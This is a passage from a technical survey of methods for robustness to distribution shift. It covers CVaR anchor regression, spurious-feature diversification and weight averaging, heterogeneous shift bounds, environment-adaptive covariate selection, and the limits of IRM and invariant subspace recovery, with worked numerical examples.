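which is ordinary anchor regression when α = 1. With α = 0.1, the penalty can concentrate entirely on the rare environments. Their second moment is 9 for the second feature, so γ = 1 is enough to cover the rare shift. It also covers the common one, because the penalty can concentrate on those environments instead.

In this example, the expected errors can be lower in the rare environments because the label's noise has variance 1 there, compared with 2 in the common environments.

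| Predictor | Weights | Error, common shifts | Error, rare shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (γ = 1) | (0.34, 0.34) | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Lowest worst-environment error | (0.34, 0.35) | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | (0.09, 0.09) | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| Anchor regression, equal weights, γ = 2 | (0.33, 0.09) | 3.50 | 2.46 |
| CVaR anchor regression, α = 0.1, γ = 1 | (0.41, 0.14) | 3.45 | 2.45 |

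CVaR anchor regression has a lower error than anchor regression with γ = 10 in both kinds of environment. It keeps a substantial weight on the first feature, which never shifted far. Minimizing the worst environment's error gives almost the same predictor as ERM, because the common environments have noisier labels and that noise masks the added error from the rare shift. The CVaR penalty avoids this problem because it depends only on mean residuals.

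When some environments have much less data than others, Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend giving every environment equal weight in the penalty, which is simpler than the CVaR method. With the four environments here weighted equally, the second moments are 0.5 and 4.5, so γ = 2 covers all the training shifts and the errors are close to those of the CVaR method. This works only because the rare shifts make up half of the environments. If the common data came from 18 equally large environments and the rare data from 2, equal weighting would change nothing, while the CVaR penalty would work as before.

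### What the CVaR version guarantees

Londschien proves that the new loss also exactly equals the worst-case error over a set of shifts. The set contains every shift that anchor regression would allow under some reweighting of the training environments that raises no environment's weight by more than a factor of 1/α. For small enough α and γ = 1, it is the smallest convex region containing every training shift and its mirror image. In the example, this region is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±3), while anchor regression needs a circle of radius 3 to cover the same shifts. The user now chooses two numbers, α and γ, but the training shifts still determine the directions.

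The theorem holds even if environments have different noise levels, but it then bounds the error at the average noise level. The error in an environment with an ordinary shift but unusually noisy labels can exceed the bound.

If the shifts follow a normal or other elliptical distribution, the method gives the same population predictor as anchor regression with a larger γ. For normal shifts, α = 0.1 and γ = 1 correspond to a γ of about 4.4 in ordinary anchor regression. The ordinary method is the better choice for elliptical shifts because estimating a tail average adds sampling variance. In small environments, the estimated mean residuals can also be large by chance, and the penalty may then concentrate on noise.

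Londschien ran 500 simulations for each of three examples in which the shifts were not elliptical or the linear model was wrong. With at least 1,000 observations, lowering α reduced the median and 90th-percentile error in all three. In smaller samples, it could raise the error in one of them. These examples were designed to suit the method, so they show that the extra variance can be worth accepting but don't show how often real data have such shifts.

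For the test on real data, Londschien trained models on about 6 million New York City taxi trips from July 2019 to predict the logarithm of the total amount paid, with 261 pickup zones as environments. The test set had about 200,000 trips from April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst 10% of zones, at a similar mean error, for linear models, boosted trees and neural networks. The guarantee applies only to the linear models, so the results for the other two are purely empirical. Londschien also matched the models by their mean error in April 2020, which was not available at training time, so the comparison shows that better combinations of α and γ existed but not that they could have been chosen using the training data.

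## Spurious features that fail independently of one another

Anchor regression limits the error caused by a shift by relying less on the features that shifted in training. A predictor can also limit this error by relying on many spurious features at once, so that no single feature's failure decides the prediction. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) argues that using more spurious features can raise out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on test data from a new distribution. A simple majority vote shows that this depends on how the features fail.

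### A vote among unreliable features

In a task with two classes, several spurious features may each point to one class. If each feature is right 70% of the time at test, independently of the others, a majority vote of three is right 78.4% of the time. This is the probability that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). The table compares this case with two other ways the features could behave.

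| Behaviour at test | One feature | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 70% of the time, independently | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| Each right 70% of the time, all failing together | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Each right 30% of the time, independently | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |

Extra features don't help if they all fail on the same examples, and they do harm if they are wrong more often than right. In the Coloured MNIST test environment, colour predicts the label correctly only 10% of the time, so a majority vote of three such colours with independent errors would be correct 2.8% of the time.

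Partial dependence limits how much combining features helps. If a shared cause makes all the features right or wrong together in half of the cases, and they behave independently in the other half, even a vote of infinitely many features is right only 85% of the time. Dependence has a similar effect in the additive-shift model. Averaging k features whose shifts are independent with variance v leaves a shift with variance v/k, but if all the features shift by the same amount, the variance stays at v.

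### The model with many spurious features

Lin and colleagues' model has three classes. Invariant features always indicate the right class, and so do spurious features in training. At test time, each spurious feature instead indicates a class chosen uniformly at random from the three with probability p, independently of the other spurious features. It therefore indicates the right class with probability 1 − 2p/3 and each wrong class with probability p/3.

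This is a scalar model in p, and it assumes that all spurious features fail equally often and independently. It also rules out features that become systematically misleading, because the correct class remains the most likely for every p below 1. The training data provide no evidence for or against these assumptions, since no spurious feature fails in training.

With little noise and no overlap between the patterns of different features, a classifier fitted to the training data amounts to a vote. Each feature it uses gives one point to the class it indicates. In Lin and colleagues' main example, two models each use two invariant and three spurious features, with none in common. A single model is wrong if all three spurious features indicate the same wrong class, which then wins by 3 points to 2. If two indicate one wrong class and the third indicates the other, there is a tie, which counts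 as half an error. The expected error is 5p³/27, or 13.5% at p = 0.9. (The paper's main text has p³/9, but its proof and simulations support 5p³/27.)

Adding the two models' outputs gives a vote with four invariant and six spurious features. A wrong class can now win outright only if at least five of the six spurious features point to it, and the error at p = 0.9 drops to 2.7%.

The combined model also has twice as many invariant features, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the spurious ones. Counting votes for other combinations isolates that effect. Each predictor in the next table gives its two invariant features a weight of 1, and p is 0.9.

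| Spurious features used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Three, with weight 1 each | 86.5% |
| Six, with weight 1 each | 80.6% |
| Six, with weight ½ each (equivalent to the combined model) | 97.3% |

Spreading the same total weight over more spurious features helps, but adding more of them at full weight makes the predictor worse. Lin and colleagues' general formula implies the same. In it, accuracy rises with

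[(1 − p)nₛ + nᵥ] / √nₛ,

where nₛ and nᵥ are the numbers of spurious and invariant features. For a fixed nᵥ, this falls until nₛ reaches nᵥ/(1 − p), which is 20 in the example, and rises only after that. At full weight, it would take more than 133 spurious features to do better than three.

### Diversifying or removing

Most work on spurious correlations tries to remove them from the predictor. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a family of methods that accept spurious correlations in the data but try to prevent the model from learning them. IRM is designed for the same purpose. In Lin and colleagues' own model, a predictor that uses only invariant features is perfect for every p, although they present their finding as contrary to this approach. Their case for diversifying is partly practical, since methods such as IRM often fail to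 beat ERM on real datasets, while combining models is easy and often works.

The two approaches also measure success differently. Lin and colleagues average accuracy over randomly drawn test environments, whereas the robust risk is the risk in the worst environment. In Lin and colleagues' model, when a spurious feature fails in an environment, it fails for a whole class. For example, all the dogs might appear on grass. At p = 0.9, the probability of drawing an environment where a given class is almost always misclassified is 5.4% for a single model and 1.0% for the combined one. But in the worst environment, where all the spurious features indicate the same wrong class, both models misclassify almost every example of the given class.

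A predictor that also uses spurious features can beat the best invariant predictor when the invariant features are imperfect. Suppose shape is right 75% of the time, as in Coloured MNIST, and two independent spurious features are each right 70% of the time at test. A majority vote of the three is right with probability 0.75 × 0.91 + 0.25 × 0.49 = 80.5%, so removing the spurious features would lower accuracy by 5.5 points. This benefit again requires that the spurious features stay better than chance and don't fail together.

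### MultiColorMNIST and SingleColorMNIST

To test the idea on neural networks, Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST, which has ten classes of digits and 32 coloured patches in each image. In training, the label determines the colour of every patch. At test time, each patch independently has probability p of taking one of ten colours at random. SingleColorMNIST is the same except that all 32 patches share one colour, so there is only one spurious feature. Lin and colleagues trained small two-layer networks from different random starting points and summed their outputs. The table gives the average test accuracy by the number of networks combined.

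| p | MultiColor: 1 network | 2 networks | 16 networks | SingleColor: 1 network | 16 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.7% | 78.9% | 86.8% | 37.4% | 37.4% |
| 0.8 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 64.9% | 27.9% | 27.8% |
| 0.9 | 26.7% | 29.9% | 34.5% | 19.3% | 19.2% |

Combining networks helped only when there were several spurious features. Lin and colleagues also blacked out one patch at a time and found that different networks relied on different patches, while the combined model relied on more of them. This is good evidence for the mechanism they propose.

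This result is weaker evidence against removing spurious features. A classifier that used only the colour in SingleColorMNIST would have an accuracy of 1 − 0.9p, or 37%, 28% and 19% for the three values of p. The networks' accuracies match these almost exactly, so they had evidently learned to ignore the digit. Yet the digit still determines the label at test, and changing p would not affect a classifier that used only its shape. Lin and colleagues compare the combined networks with single networks, not with such a classifier. Even predictors that use only colour could have been more accurate. At p = 0.7, choosing the class indicated by the largest number of the 32 patches would be right more than 95% of the time.

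### Combining outputs and averaging weights

Lin and colleagues developed their theory to explain WiSE-FT, an existing method that averages the weights of two versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and text. One version is the original, and the other was trained further (fine-tuned) on the ImageNet photograph collection. On five variants of ImageNet with sketches, unusual poses and other changes, the original model had an average accuracy of 58.1%, the fine-tuned one 53.8%, and the averaged one 63.0%.

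Some of the gain came from images that both original models got wrong. Lin and colleagues use the example of a brown dog on grass to show how this can happen. One model relies on the background and scores dog, cow and camel at 0.4, 0.6 and 0, so it predicts a cow. The other relies on fur colour, scores them at 0.4, 0 and 0.6, and predicts a camel. The average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combined prediction is a dog. Heat maps of the image regions each model used suggest that CLIP and its fine-tuned version rely on different features, but they don't show which of these are spurious.

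Averaging two models' weights can give different results from averaging their outputs. In Lin and colleagues' simplified setup, each model has one set of weights that selects features and another that turns them into a prediction. If both models use a feature, averaging outputs makes it count twice as much as a feature that only one model uses. Averaging weights makes it count four times as much, because its weight is twice as large in both sets. Weight averaging is therefore better if the models share mostly invariant features, and worse if they share mostly spurious ones.

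Lin and colleagues conjecture that shared features are more often invariant, because there are fewer invariant features to choose from. Weight averaging beat output averaging on the ImageNet variants, but did no better on four datasets of scenes, cars, textures and food, where fine-tuning on ImageNet should have taught the model few relevant invariant features. These results fit the conjecture, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved it.

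Combining models also works less well if one is much more confident than the other, because the more confident model's mistakes then dominate. On one ImageNet variant, the fine-tuned CLIP had an average confidence above 70% but an accuracy of 37%. Lin and colleagues therefore propose BANG (balanced averaging), which fine-tunes with label smoothing and Mixup before averaging the weights. Label smoothing replaces a target probability of 1 with a lower value, and Mixup trains on blends of pairs of images and their labels. Average accuracy on the five variants rose from 63.0% to 64.9%.

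These changes also improved the fine-tuned model, so better-balanced confidence may not explain the whole gain. Reducing the ordinary fine-tuned model's share in the average gave 64.1%, which suggests balance explains more than half of the gain. However, Lin and colleagues chose the best share separately for each test dataset, so this figure is probably somewhat too high.

### What other studies found

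*Fuse to Forget* (2023) supports the idea that averaging dilutes spurious features. It averaged three text classifiers that had each learned a different artificial shortcut. Models near the average retained the least of the shortcuts but could still do the original task. Rojas and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Functional Diversity in Weight-Ensembling*, also found that diversity among models helps weight averaging, but they qualified how much diversity alone improves accuracy.

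Averaging weights does not always work better than combining outputs. In *Improving OOD Generalization of Pre-trained Encoders via Aligned Embedding-Space Ensembles* (2024), directly averaging the weights of several encoders made their embeddings 36% to 66% worse than those of the individual models. A more careful averaging method only matched the individual models, while aligning and combining the models' embeddings did better both in and out of distribution. Lin and colleagues note that weight averaging usually needs models that start from the same pre-trained network.

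*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that ensembles of small language models did better out of distribution than larger single models. This supports combining models in general, but the gain could come from invariant features that a single model misses, not only from diluting spurious ones.

Removing spurious features can also work alongside weight averaging. *StarFT* (2025) fine-tunes models like CLIP while penalizing reliance on spurious features. A stronger penalty raised OOD accuracy but lowered accuracy on the training distribution. When weight averaging was added to every method compared, StarFT had the highest average OOD accuracy.

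### When one feature shifts more than another

Lin and colleagues assume that all spurious features are equally likely to fail. In *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023) instead study two features that shift by different amounts. They show that ERM's test error can depend mainly on the shift in the feature whose effect is harder to learn, even if the other shifts much more.

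Let X₁ be the easier feature and X₂ the harder one, and suppose that

E[Y | X₁, X₂] = f∗(X₁) + g∗(X₂).

ERM fits f and g to the training data. Let ν₁₂ be the largest factor by which any event involving the two features can become more likely at test than in training, and let ν₂ be the same factor for X₂ alone. Under the usual bound, the excess error (the error above the lowest possible) grows by at most a factor of ν₁₂. A large shift in X₁ makes this bound very loose.

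Simchowitz and colleagues get a tighter bound by splitting the prediction error in two. Because the features can be correlated in training, g can compensate for part of the error in f. Let b(X₂) be the average of f(X₁) − f∗(X₁) in training for a given value of X₂. The total error is then

(f − f∗ − b) + (g − g∗ + b).

The two brackets are uncorrelated in training, so their mean squares, R₁ and R₂, add up to the excess training error. The second bracket depends only on X₂, so its mean square can grow by at most ν₂. The brackets may become correlated at test, which costs at most a factor of 2, and so

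excess test error ≤ 2(ν₁₂R₁ + ν₂R₂).

For example, let ν₁₂ = 100, ν₂ = 2 and the excess training error be 0.1. The usual bound is 10. If R₁ = 0.001 and R₂ = 0.099, the new bound is about 0.6. If R₁ and R₂ are both 0.05, the new bound is 10.2, which is no improvement.

The main theorem shows that ERM can make R₁ small without any special training method. A g that is hard to learn slows down the learning of f, but the error from learning g enters R₁ roughly squared. If that error is about 0.1, it adds about 0.01 to R₁, ignoring constants and logarithms.

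The theorem needs several assumptions, and they exclude most of the shifts discussed so far:

- **The average label for given features stays the same.** This covariate-shift assumption excludes Coloured MNIST and the additive-shift model with correlated noises.
- **The two effects add up, and the model can represent both.** This excludes interactions between the features. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows why the second part matters: if the best available model is off by up to ε, ERM's test error can be about ε² times the density ratio, even with unlimited data. With ε = 0.1 and a ratio of 100, that is an error of 1.
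- **The functions available for g can absorb the correction b.** This holds, for example, if the features are independent in training and g can include any constant.
- **The functions are bounded and the density ratios are finite.** Simchowitz and colleagues partly relax the condition on the ratios. As stated, it excludes MultiColorMNIST, where patches that disagree about the label are common at test but never occur in training.

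The bound applies when the training data contain enough examples where the features disagree for ERM to learn how much each one matters. If the background always matches the animal in training, the data aren't enough to separate their effects, so the bound doesn't contradict the finding that networks often rely too much on easy features such as backgrounds.

In their experiments, Simchowitz and colleagues called a feature simpler if a model made fewer errors on a prediction task involving it when there was no shift. Networks were more robust to shifts in the simpler feature in artificial regressions, images of birds and faces, and a simulated robot arm that pushed an object. Most of the models were not additive, so these tests go beyond the theorem. The comparison on Waterbirds, the bird dataset, is hard to interpret because its "complex" feature was the type of bird, which is the label itself,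 so the test compared a change in the backgrounds with a change in the proportions of the labels.

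## Choosing which features to trust from unlabelled inputs

Anchor regression and model averaging each produce one predictor during training and use it in every environment. But inputs from a new environment are often available well before labels, and they can contain evidence of what has shifted. In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (EACS), Zuo and Wang (2026) use this evidence to choose which features to rely on in each environment. The method suits shifts that make only some features unreliable.

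### When a spurious feature helps and when it harms

In their running example, the label has two causes, C₁ and C₂, but the data include only C₂. Both causes also affect a third variable, X, which the data do include:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + ξ

X = C₁ − C₂ + ε

All four terms on the right are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. X has no effect on Y, but it is a proxy for the missing cause, because X + C₂ = C₁ + ε. Three disturbances can occur: a shift in the mean of C₁, extra noise in C₂, or extra noise in X.

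Zuo and Wang compare least-squares predictors fitted to the pooled training data. The one that uses both features is

μ₀ + C₂ + b(X + C₂ − μ₀),

where μ₀ is the pooled training mean of C₁ and b is the weight on the proxy. Without X, b is 0. Let m be the difference between the mean of C₁ in the test environment and μ₀, and let q be the variance of ε plus any noise added to X. The expected squared errors are then

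C₂ only: 2 + m²

C₂ and X: 1 + (1 − b)²(1 + m²) + b²q.

Using X removes part of the error due to C₁ but adds b²q. Dropping X is better exactly when q is greater than (2 − b)(1 + m²)/b. In the main simulation, b works out at about 0.46 and μ₀ at 0.67, which gives these errors:

| Disturbance at test | C₂ only | C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 1.63 |
| Mean of C₁ shifts by 4 | 13.11 | 4.78 |
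| Noise with standard deviation 4 in C₂ | 2.44 | 1.63 |
| Noise with standard deviation 4 in X | 2.44 | 4.98 |

When C₁ shifts, X shifts with it, so the second predictor partly follows the change. Noise in C₂ moves X by the same amount in the opposite direction, so it cancels in X + C₂. Noise in X alone does not cancel, and once its standard deviation exceeds about 2, including X hurts prediction more than it helps. So no fixed set of features is best in every environment.

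Using only invariant features can discard useful ones. If the mean of C₁ differs between training environments, the average label for a given C₂ differs too, and adding X does not remove the difference. No invariant features are then left, so the method can only predict a constant, which is worse in every environment than using C₂. If the training environments differ only in the noise in C₂ or X, C₂ is invariant, but using it alone loses the benefit of X in environments where X is reliable.

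### How EACS makes the choice

The basic version of EACS has four steps:

1. Fit one predictor for each candidate subset of features, using the pooled labelled data. These predictors form a library and don't change afterwards. The example has four: no features, C₂, X, and both.
2. Summarize the inputs of each training environment in a few numbers. The example uses the standard deviations of C₂ and X and their correlation.
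3. Measure every predictor's error in every training environment. Then fit a gate, a rule that turns a summary into weights on the predictors, so that the average weighted error is as low as possible.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled inputs and apply the gate. The final prediction comes from the predictor with the largest weight or from a weighted average.

The gate in the example is a decision tree with at most two levels of splits. It can work because the variance of X minus the variance of C₂ is 1 + q, so the summary shows how noisy X has become. The gate is fitted to the size of the errors, not just to which predictor had the smaller error, so a wrong choice between two nearly equal predictors is penalized only slightly.

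EACS doesn't need to know which features are causes. However, p features have 2ᵖ subsets, so the library quickly becomes too large as p grows. When it does, Zuo and Wang propose a continuous version that gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1 and trains the gate and a shared predictor together.

### What the guarantee covers

Zuo and Wang prove a bound for the basic version. It assumes that the training and test environments are independent draws from one distribution of environments, and that the squared error never exceeds some number B. With probability at least 95%, the gate's expected error in a new environment exceeds that of the best available gate by at most

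4r + 2B√(log 20 / 2N) + 2a,

plus any error from imperfect optimization. N is the number of training environments, r grows with the flexibility of the library and the gate, and a is the error from estimating each predictor's risk with limited data. With 60 environments, the middle term alone is 0.32B, so the bound is too loose to predict performance at that scale. It does show that the error approaches that of the best gate as both the environments and the observations in each become numerous, provided that r and a shrink to zero.

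The guarantee is for the average environment, not the worst one. It is also only for how EACS performs relative to the best gate, which may be poor if the summary omits the relevant information.

### Simulations

Zuo and Wang tested EACS on 60 environments, 20 for each kind of disturbance, with disturbance sizes from 0 to 4. In the reference setting, training used the same number of environments per disturbance and the same range of sizes, with 100 observations in each environment. The table gives mean squared errors over 1,000 replications. "Noisy labels" means that the label noise in training had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1.

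| Training setting | EACS | C₂ only | C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.11 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| 5 environments per disturbance | 2.15 | 3.38 | 2.30 |
| 5 environments per disturbance, noisy labels | 2.80 | 3.52 | 2.49 |
| 5 observations per environment, noisy labels | 3.96 | 4.08 | 3.34 |
| Summary has only the standard deviation of C₂ | 2.36 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| Disturbances up to 2 | 2.10 | 3.49 | 2.33 |
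| No disturbances | 2.42 | 3.83 | 2.42 |

In the reference setting, the error formulas above give an error of 2.09 for picking the better predictor in every test environment, so EACS nearly always chose correctly. Having few environments made little difference when the labels were clean. EACS did worse than always keeping X when the labels were noisy and there was little data, because it could not reliably measure where X helped.

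The training disturbances could be milder than those at test, but some had to be strong enough to make X harmful. With training disturbances up to 2, X becomes harmful at a standard deviation of about 1.6 according to the formulas, so the training data still contained examples of harm. In a separate simulation with disturbances up to 0.8, EACS had an error of 2.37, the same as the formulas give for always keeping X.

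### Selecting features or adjusting their weights

EACS can keep X, drop it or average the two predictions, but the best weight on X changes gradually. Within one environment, that weight is 1/(1 + q), which falls from 0.5 without added noise to 0.06 when the noise has a standard deviation of 4. Zuo and Wang therefore also tested a contextual predictor, a linear model in which every weight can vary with the summary. In the reference setting, its error was 1.81, clearly lower than that of EACS.

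The contextual predictor's extra flexibility was a disadvantage in two situations. Adding eight irrelevant features raised its error to 3.02, while the error of EACS stayed at 2.15. When the training disturbances went only up to 2, the contextual predictor had to extrapolate its weights, and its error was 2.36, compared with 2.11 for EACS.

The results on real data were modest. EACS had a mean squared error of 33.78 on the Washington bicycle rentals used to test anchor regression, again with days as environments. Least squares had an error of 35.08, and the contextual predictor 30.37. Anchor regression did no better than least squares, but Zuo and Wang chose its γ using average error rather than error on the worst days. Cross-validation always led to averaging the library's predictors rather than selecting one, so the gain is not evidence for strict selection. The summary also uses the whole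 day's weather, which a forecaster would not have in the morning.

The second test was to predict income from 2018 US census data, with 51 environments (states and territories) and 590 feature columns. The continuous version of EACS, which the guarantee doesn't cover, had an error of 0.6140, compared with 0.6134 for the contextual predictor and 0.6165 for least squares. These differences are small next to the variation between groups of states. Both adaptive methods learned their summaries from the data. When the summary was fixed instead, the contextual predictor's error in Alaska rose to 24.11, because Alaska's summary was far outside the training range. EACS had an error of 0.89 there, and least squares had 0.78.

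### Shifts that leave the same trace

A linear predictor's error depends partly on the means and covariances of the inputs, which can be estimated from unlabelled data. It also depends on the label's mean and its covariances with the inputs, and estimating these directly requires labels. Unlabelled inputs are therefore enough for choosing which features to trust only if the first set of quantities determines the second.

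Zuo and Wang give conditions under which the inputs' means and covariances determine the best subset of features. They consider linear causal models where environments shift the means of variables or add independent noise to them, without changing the label's own equation. Any two combinations of mean shifts that change the inputs' means equally must also change the label's mean equally. Any two combinations of added noise that change the inputs' covariance matrix equally must also change the covariances between the inputs and the label equally.

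The running example satisfies these conditions only because it excludes noise in C₁ and direct shifts in the mean of X. If we allow them, some pairs of disturbances look identical in the inputs but require opposite choices about which features to trust. The errors below use the same fitted weights as before.

| Disturbance | Change in the inputs | C₂ only | C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with variance 16 in C₁ | Variance of X rises by 16 | 18.44 | 6.35 |
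| Noise with variance 16 in X | Variance of X rises by 16 | 2.44 | 4.98 |
| Mean of C₁ shifts by 4 | Mean of X rises by 4 | 13.11 | 4.78 |
| Mean of X shifts by 4 | Mean of X rises by 4 | 2.44 | 6.30 |

Noise in C₁ also changes the label, which makes X more informative, while the same noise in X is unrelated to the label. The joint distribution of C₂ and X is the same in both cases, so neither a larger batch nor a richer summary can help distinguish them. Zuo and Wang simulated both pairs, training a new gate for each and adding the input means to the summary. EACS chose each subset equally often under the two matching shifts, so its error was between those of the fixed predictors. The contextual predictor has the same limitation because it uses the same inputs.

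A second proxy for C₁ would make it possible to distinguish noise in C₁ from noise in X. Noise in C₁ would make both proxies vary together, while noise in X would affect only X. This difference would appear in the covariance between the proxies, but not in a summary that includes only each feature's variance. Mean shifts would still be ambiguous if both proxies could shift at once, because that could look the same as a shift in C₁.

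### When the inputs are enough

The idea behind EACS appears earlier in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017), which bases its method on the hypothesis that the input distribution carries information about the prediction task. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) proves two necessary conditions for a batch of inputs to improve on the best prediction from a single input. The batch must add information about the environment, and the environment must add information about the label. The second condition fails under covariate shift, because the best prediction for a given input is the same in every environment. The first condition fails in a choice between the two noise disturbances in the table.

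Müller and colleagues also propose a warning for unfamiliar environments, based on the distance between a batch's summary and the nearest training summaries. This could catch a case like Alaska, but not noise in C₁ if the training data contained equally strong noise in X, because the batch's summary would then be close to the training summaries.

If some features are known to be stable, a classifier can adapt to a new environment without labels from it. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) use the predictions from stable features as provisional labels to learn how the spurious features behave in the test environment. They prove that, with enough unlabelled data, this gives the best possible combined classifier if the stable features are informative and the stable and spurious features are independent given the label.

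In Coloured MNIST, for example, the shape rule is right 75% of the time in every environment, so the colour rule agrees with it with probability 0.75 − 0.5p, where p is the flip probability. If the two rules agree on 30% of unlabelled test images, p must be 0.9. Reversing the colour rule then gives 90% accuracy, although the shape rule's provisional labels were only 75% accurate.

The calculation fails if shape's accuracy can also shift. Agreement on 50% of images could then mean that colour has become useless and shape is still right 75% of the time, or that shape has become useless and colour is still right 85% of the time.

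Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, study the case where the shifted features are not known in advance. They allow the labels and a limited number of features to shift together, while the other features keep the same distribution given the label and the shifted features. Unlabelled inputs identify such a shift if, for any two candidate sets of shifted features, the features outside both sets still distinguish the labels well enough. This requires fewer than half of the features to shift, since two candidate sets could otherwise cover all of them. If shape and colour are the only features, the condition fails even when only one of them shifts.

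When the inputs remain ambiguous, choosing which features to trust requires labels from the new environment or outside knowledge of which disturbances can occur. In the running example, noise with variance 16 in C₁ raises the covariance between X and the label from 0 to 16, while the same noise in X leaves it at 0. About twenty labelled examples would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases.

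## Class means that move: how many environments reveal the spurious directions

EACS chooses among features that are already separate in the data, such as temperature and humidity. In an image, or in the activations of a neural network, a spurious feature is usually a combination of many inputs that nobody knows in advance. Labelled data from several environments can reveal this combination, because spurious combinations, unlike invariant ones, change between environments. The number of environments needed depends on what changes between them and how much of that change a method uses.

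### A mixture of stable and moving features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a classification model with a label y of 1 or −1, whose probabilities are the same in every environment. The label determines the means of d_c invariant features, z_c, and d_s spurious features, z_e:

z_c ~ N(yμ_c, σ_c²I)

z_e ~ N(yμ_e, σ_e²I)

The invariant features z_c have the same mean vector μ_c and noise variance σ_c² in every environment, while the mean μ_e and variance σ_e² of the spurious features z_e depend on the environment e. The learner observes only a mixture, x = Az_c + Bz_e. The matrices A and B are fixed but unknown, and the mixing loses no information.

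The model lets the spurious means move in any direction, separately or together. It restricts the noise much more, because the single number σ_e² sets the variance of every spurious feature.

Within one environment, the best classifier gives the invariant features weights 2μ_c/σ_c² and the spurious features weights 2μ_e/σ_e². The invariant weights work in every environment, but the spurious weights can have the wrong sign in a new one.

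### Counting the equations in IRM's constraint

IRM requires the same classifier to be optimal in every training environment. Suppose its representation includes one combination of the spurious features, pᵀz_e, where p has length 1. The best weight on this combination is 2pᵀμ_e/σ_e², which is the same in every environment if

pᵀμ_e = cσ_e² for every e.

With E environments, this gives E linear equations in d_s + 1 unknowns, which are the entries of p and the constant c. If E is at most d_s, there are more unknowns than equations, so some nonzero p always solves them. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM can then keep d_s + 1 − E spurious dimensions if the mean vectors are linearly independent. Each new environment removes one dimension, so d_s + 1 environments normally leave none.

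For example, take one invariant feature with class means of ±1 and two spurious features. All noise variances are 1, and the two labels are equally common. For label 1, the spurious means are (2, 0) in the first environment and (1, 1) in the second. These means add up to 2 in both environments, so the sum of the two spurious features looks invariant. The table gives the accuracy of three predictors that satisfy IRM's constraint.

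| Predictor | Both training environments | Test with spurious means (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Sum of the spurious features | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Both | 95.8% | 28.2% |

IRM selects the last one because it has the lowest training error. A third training environment with means (1, −1) would prevent this, because the sum has mean 0 there.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint and beat the best invariant predictor in training, as in the second row. This requires a combination of spurious features that separates the classes better than the invariant features do. In their numerical examples, such predictors existed until the number of environments reached roughly d_s − d_c. A dataset with thousands of spurious dimensions and a dozen environments therefore has far too few environments for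 the constraint to remove all those dimensions.

### A nonlinear solution that looks invariant

If the mixture is nonlinear and the representation can be any function, we can no longer tell when IRM works by counting equations. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that incurs almost no IRM penalty but fails in new environments. They draw balls around each training environment's spurious class means, large enough to contain almost all of that environment's examples. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls, but outside them it uses every feature with the weights ERM would give.

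With noise variance 1 and balls of radius √(εd_s), the share of training examples outside the balls is at most

exp(−d_s · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

For 100 spurious dimensions and ε = 2, this share is about 4 in a million. The penalty shrinks with the square of the share, so the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant. If the test means lie far enough from all the training means, nearly every test example falls outside the balls and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, its error exceeds 97.5% minus the small share of test examples still inside a ball.

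The theorem proves that this solution exists, but not that ordinary training would find it. A network might learn a smoother function that happens to generalize better. But the objective does little to favor the invariant predictor over the theorem's solution, since the two differ on so few training examples. More environments help only if they roughly cover the region where test means can fall, and in that case Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM to do just as well.

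### Finding the subspace from class means

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, return to the linear mixture and find the invariant directions before fitting a classifier. Their approach, invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR), has two versions. ISR-Mean uses the class means:

1. In each environment, average the inputs with label 1. With unlimited data, the result is Aμ_c + Bμ_e.
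2. Subtract the mean of these averages over all environments. The invariant part cancels and leaves B(μ_e − μ̄), where μ̄ is the mean of the μ_e.
3. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which these vectors vary. Keep the d_c directions with the least variation.
4. Project all the inputs onto the kept directions and fit a linear classifier by ERM.

With d_s + 1 environments whose means are in general position, the vectors from step 2 vary in d_s directions and are constant in the other d_c. If the vectors don't vary along a direction v, then vᵀB = 0, so the projected input vᵀx equals vᵀAz_c and contains no spurious feature.

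ISR-Mean needs as many environments as IRM, but it is easier to compute. It uses PCA and logistic regression, which can both be solved reliably, whereas IRM's problem is non-convex and an optimizer can get stuck. With too few environments, both methods can miss the same spurious direction. In the example with means (2, 0) and (1, 1), ISR-Mean finds only the direction of their difference, (1, −1), and cannot distinguish the sum of the spurious features from the invariant feature.

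### Subtracting two covariance matrices

The difference between two mean vectors reveals one direction. The difference between two covariance matrices can reveal all the spurious directions at once, and ISR-Cov uses this:

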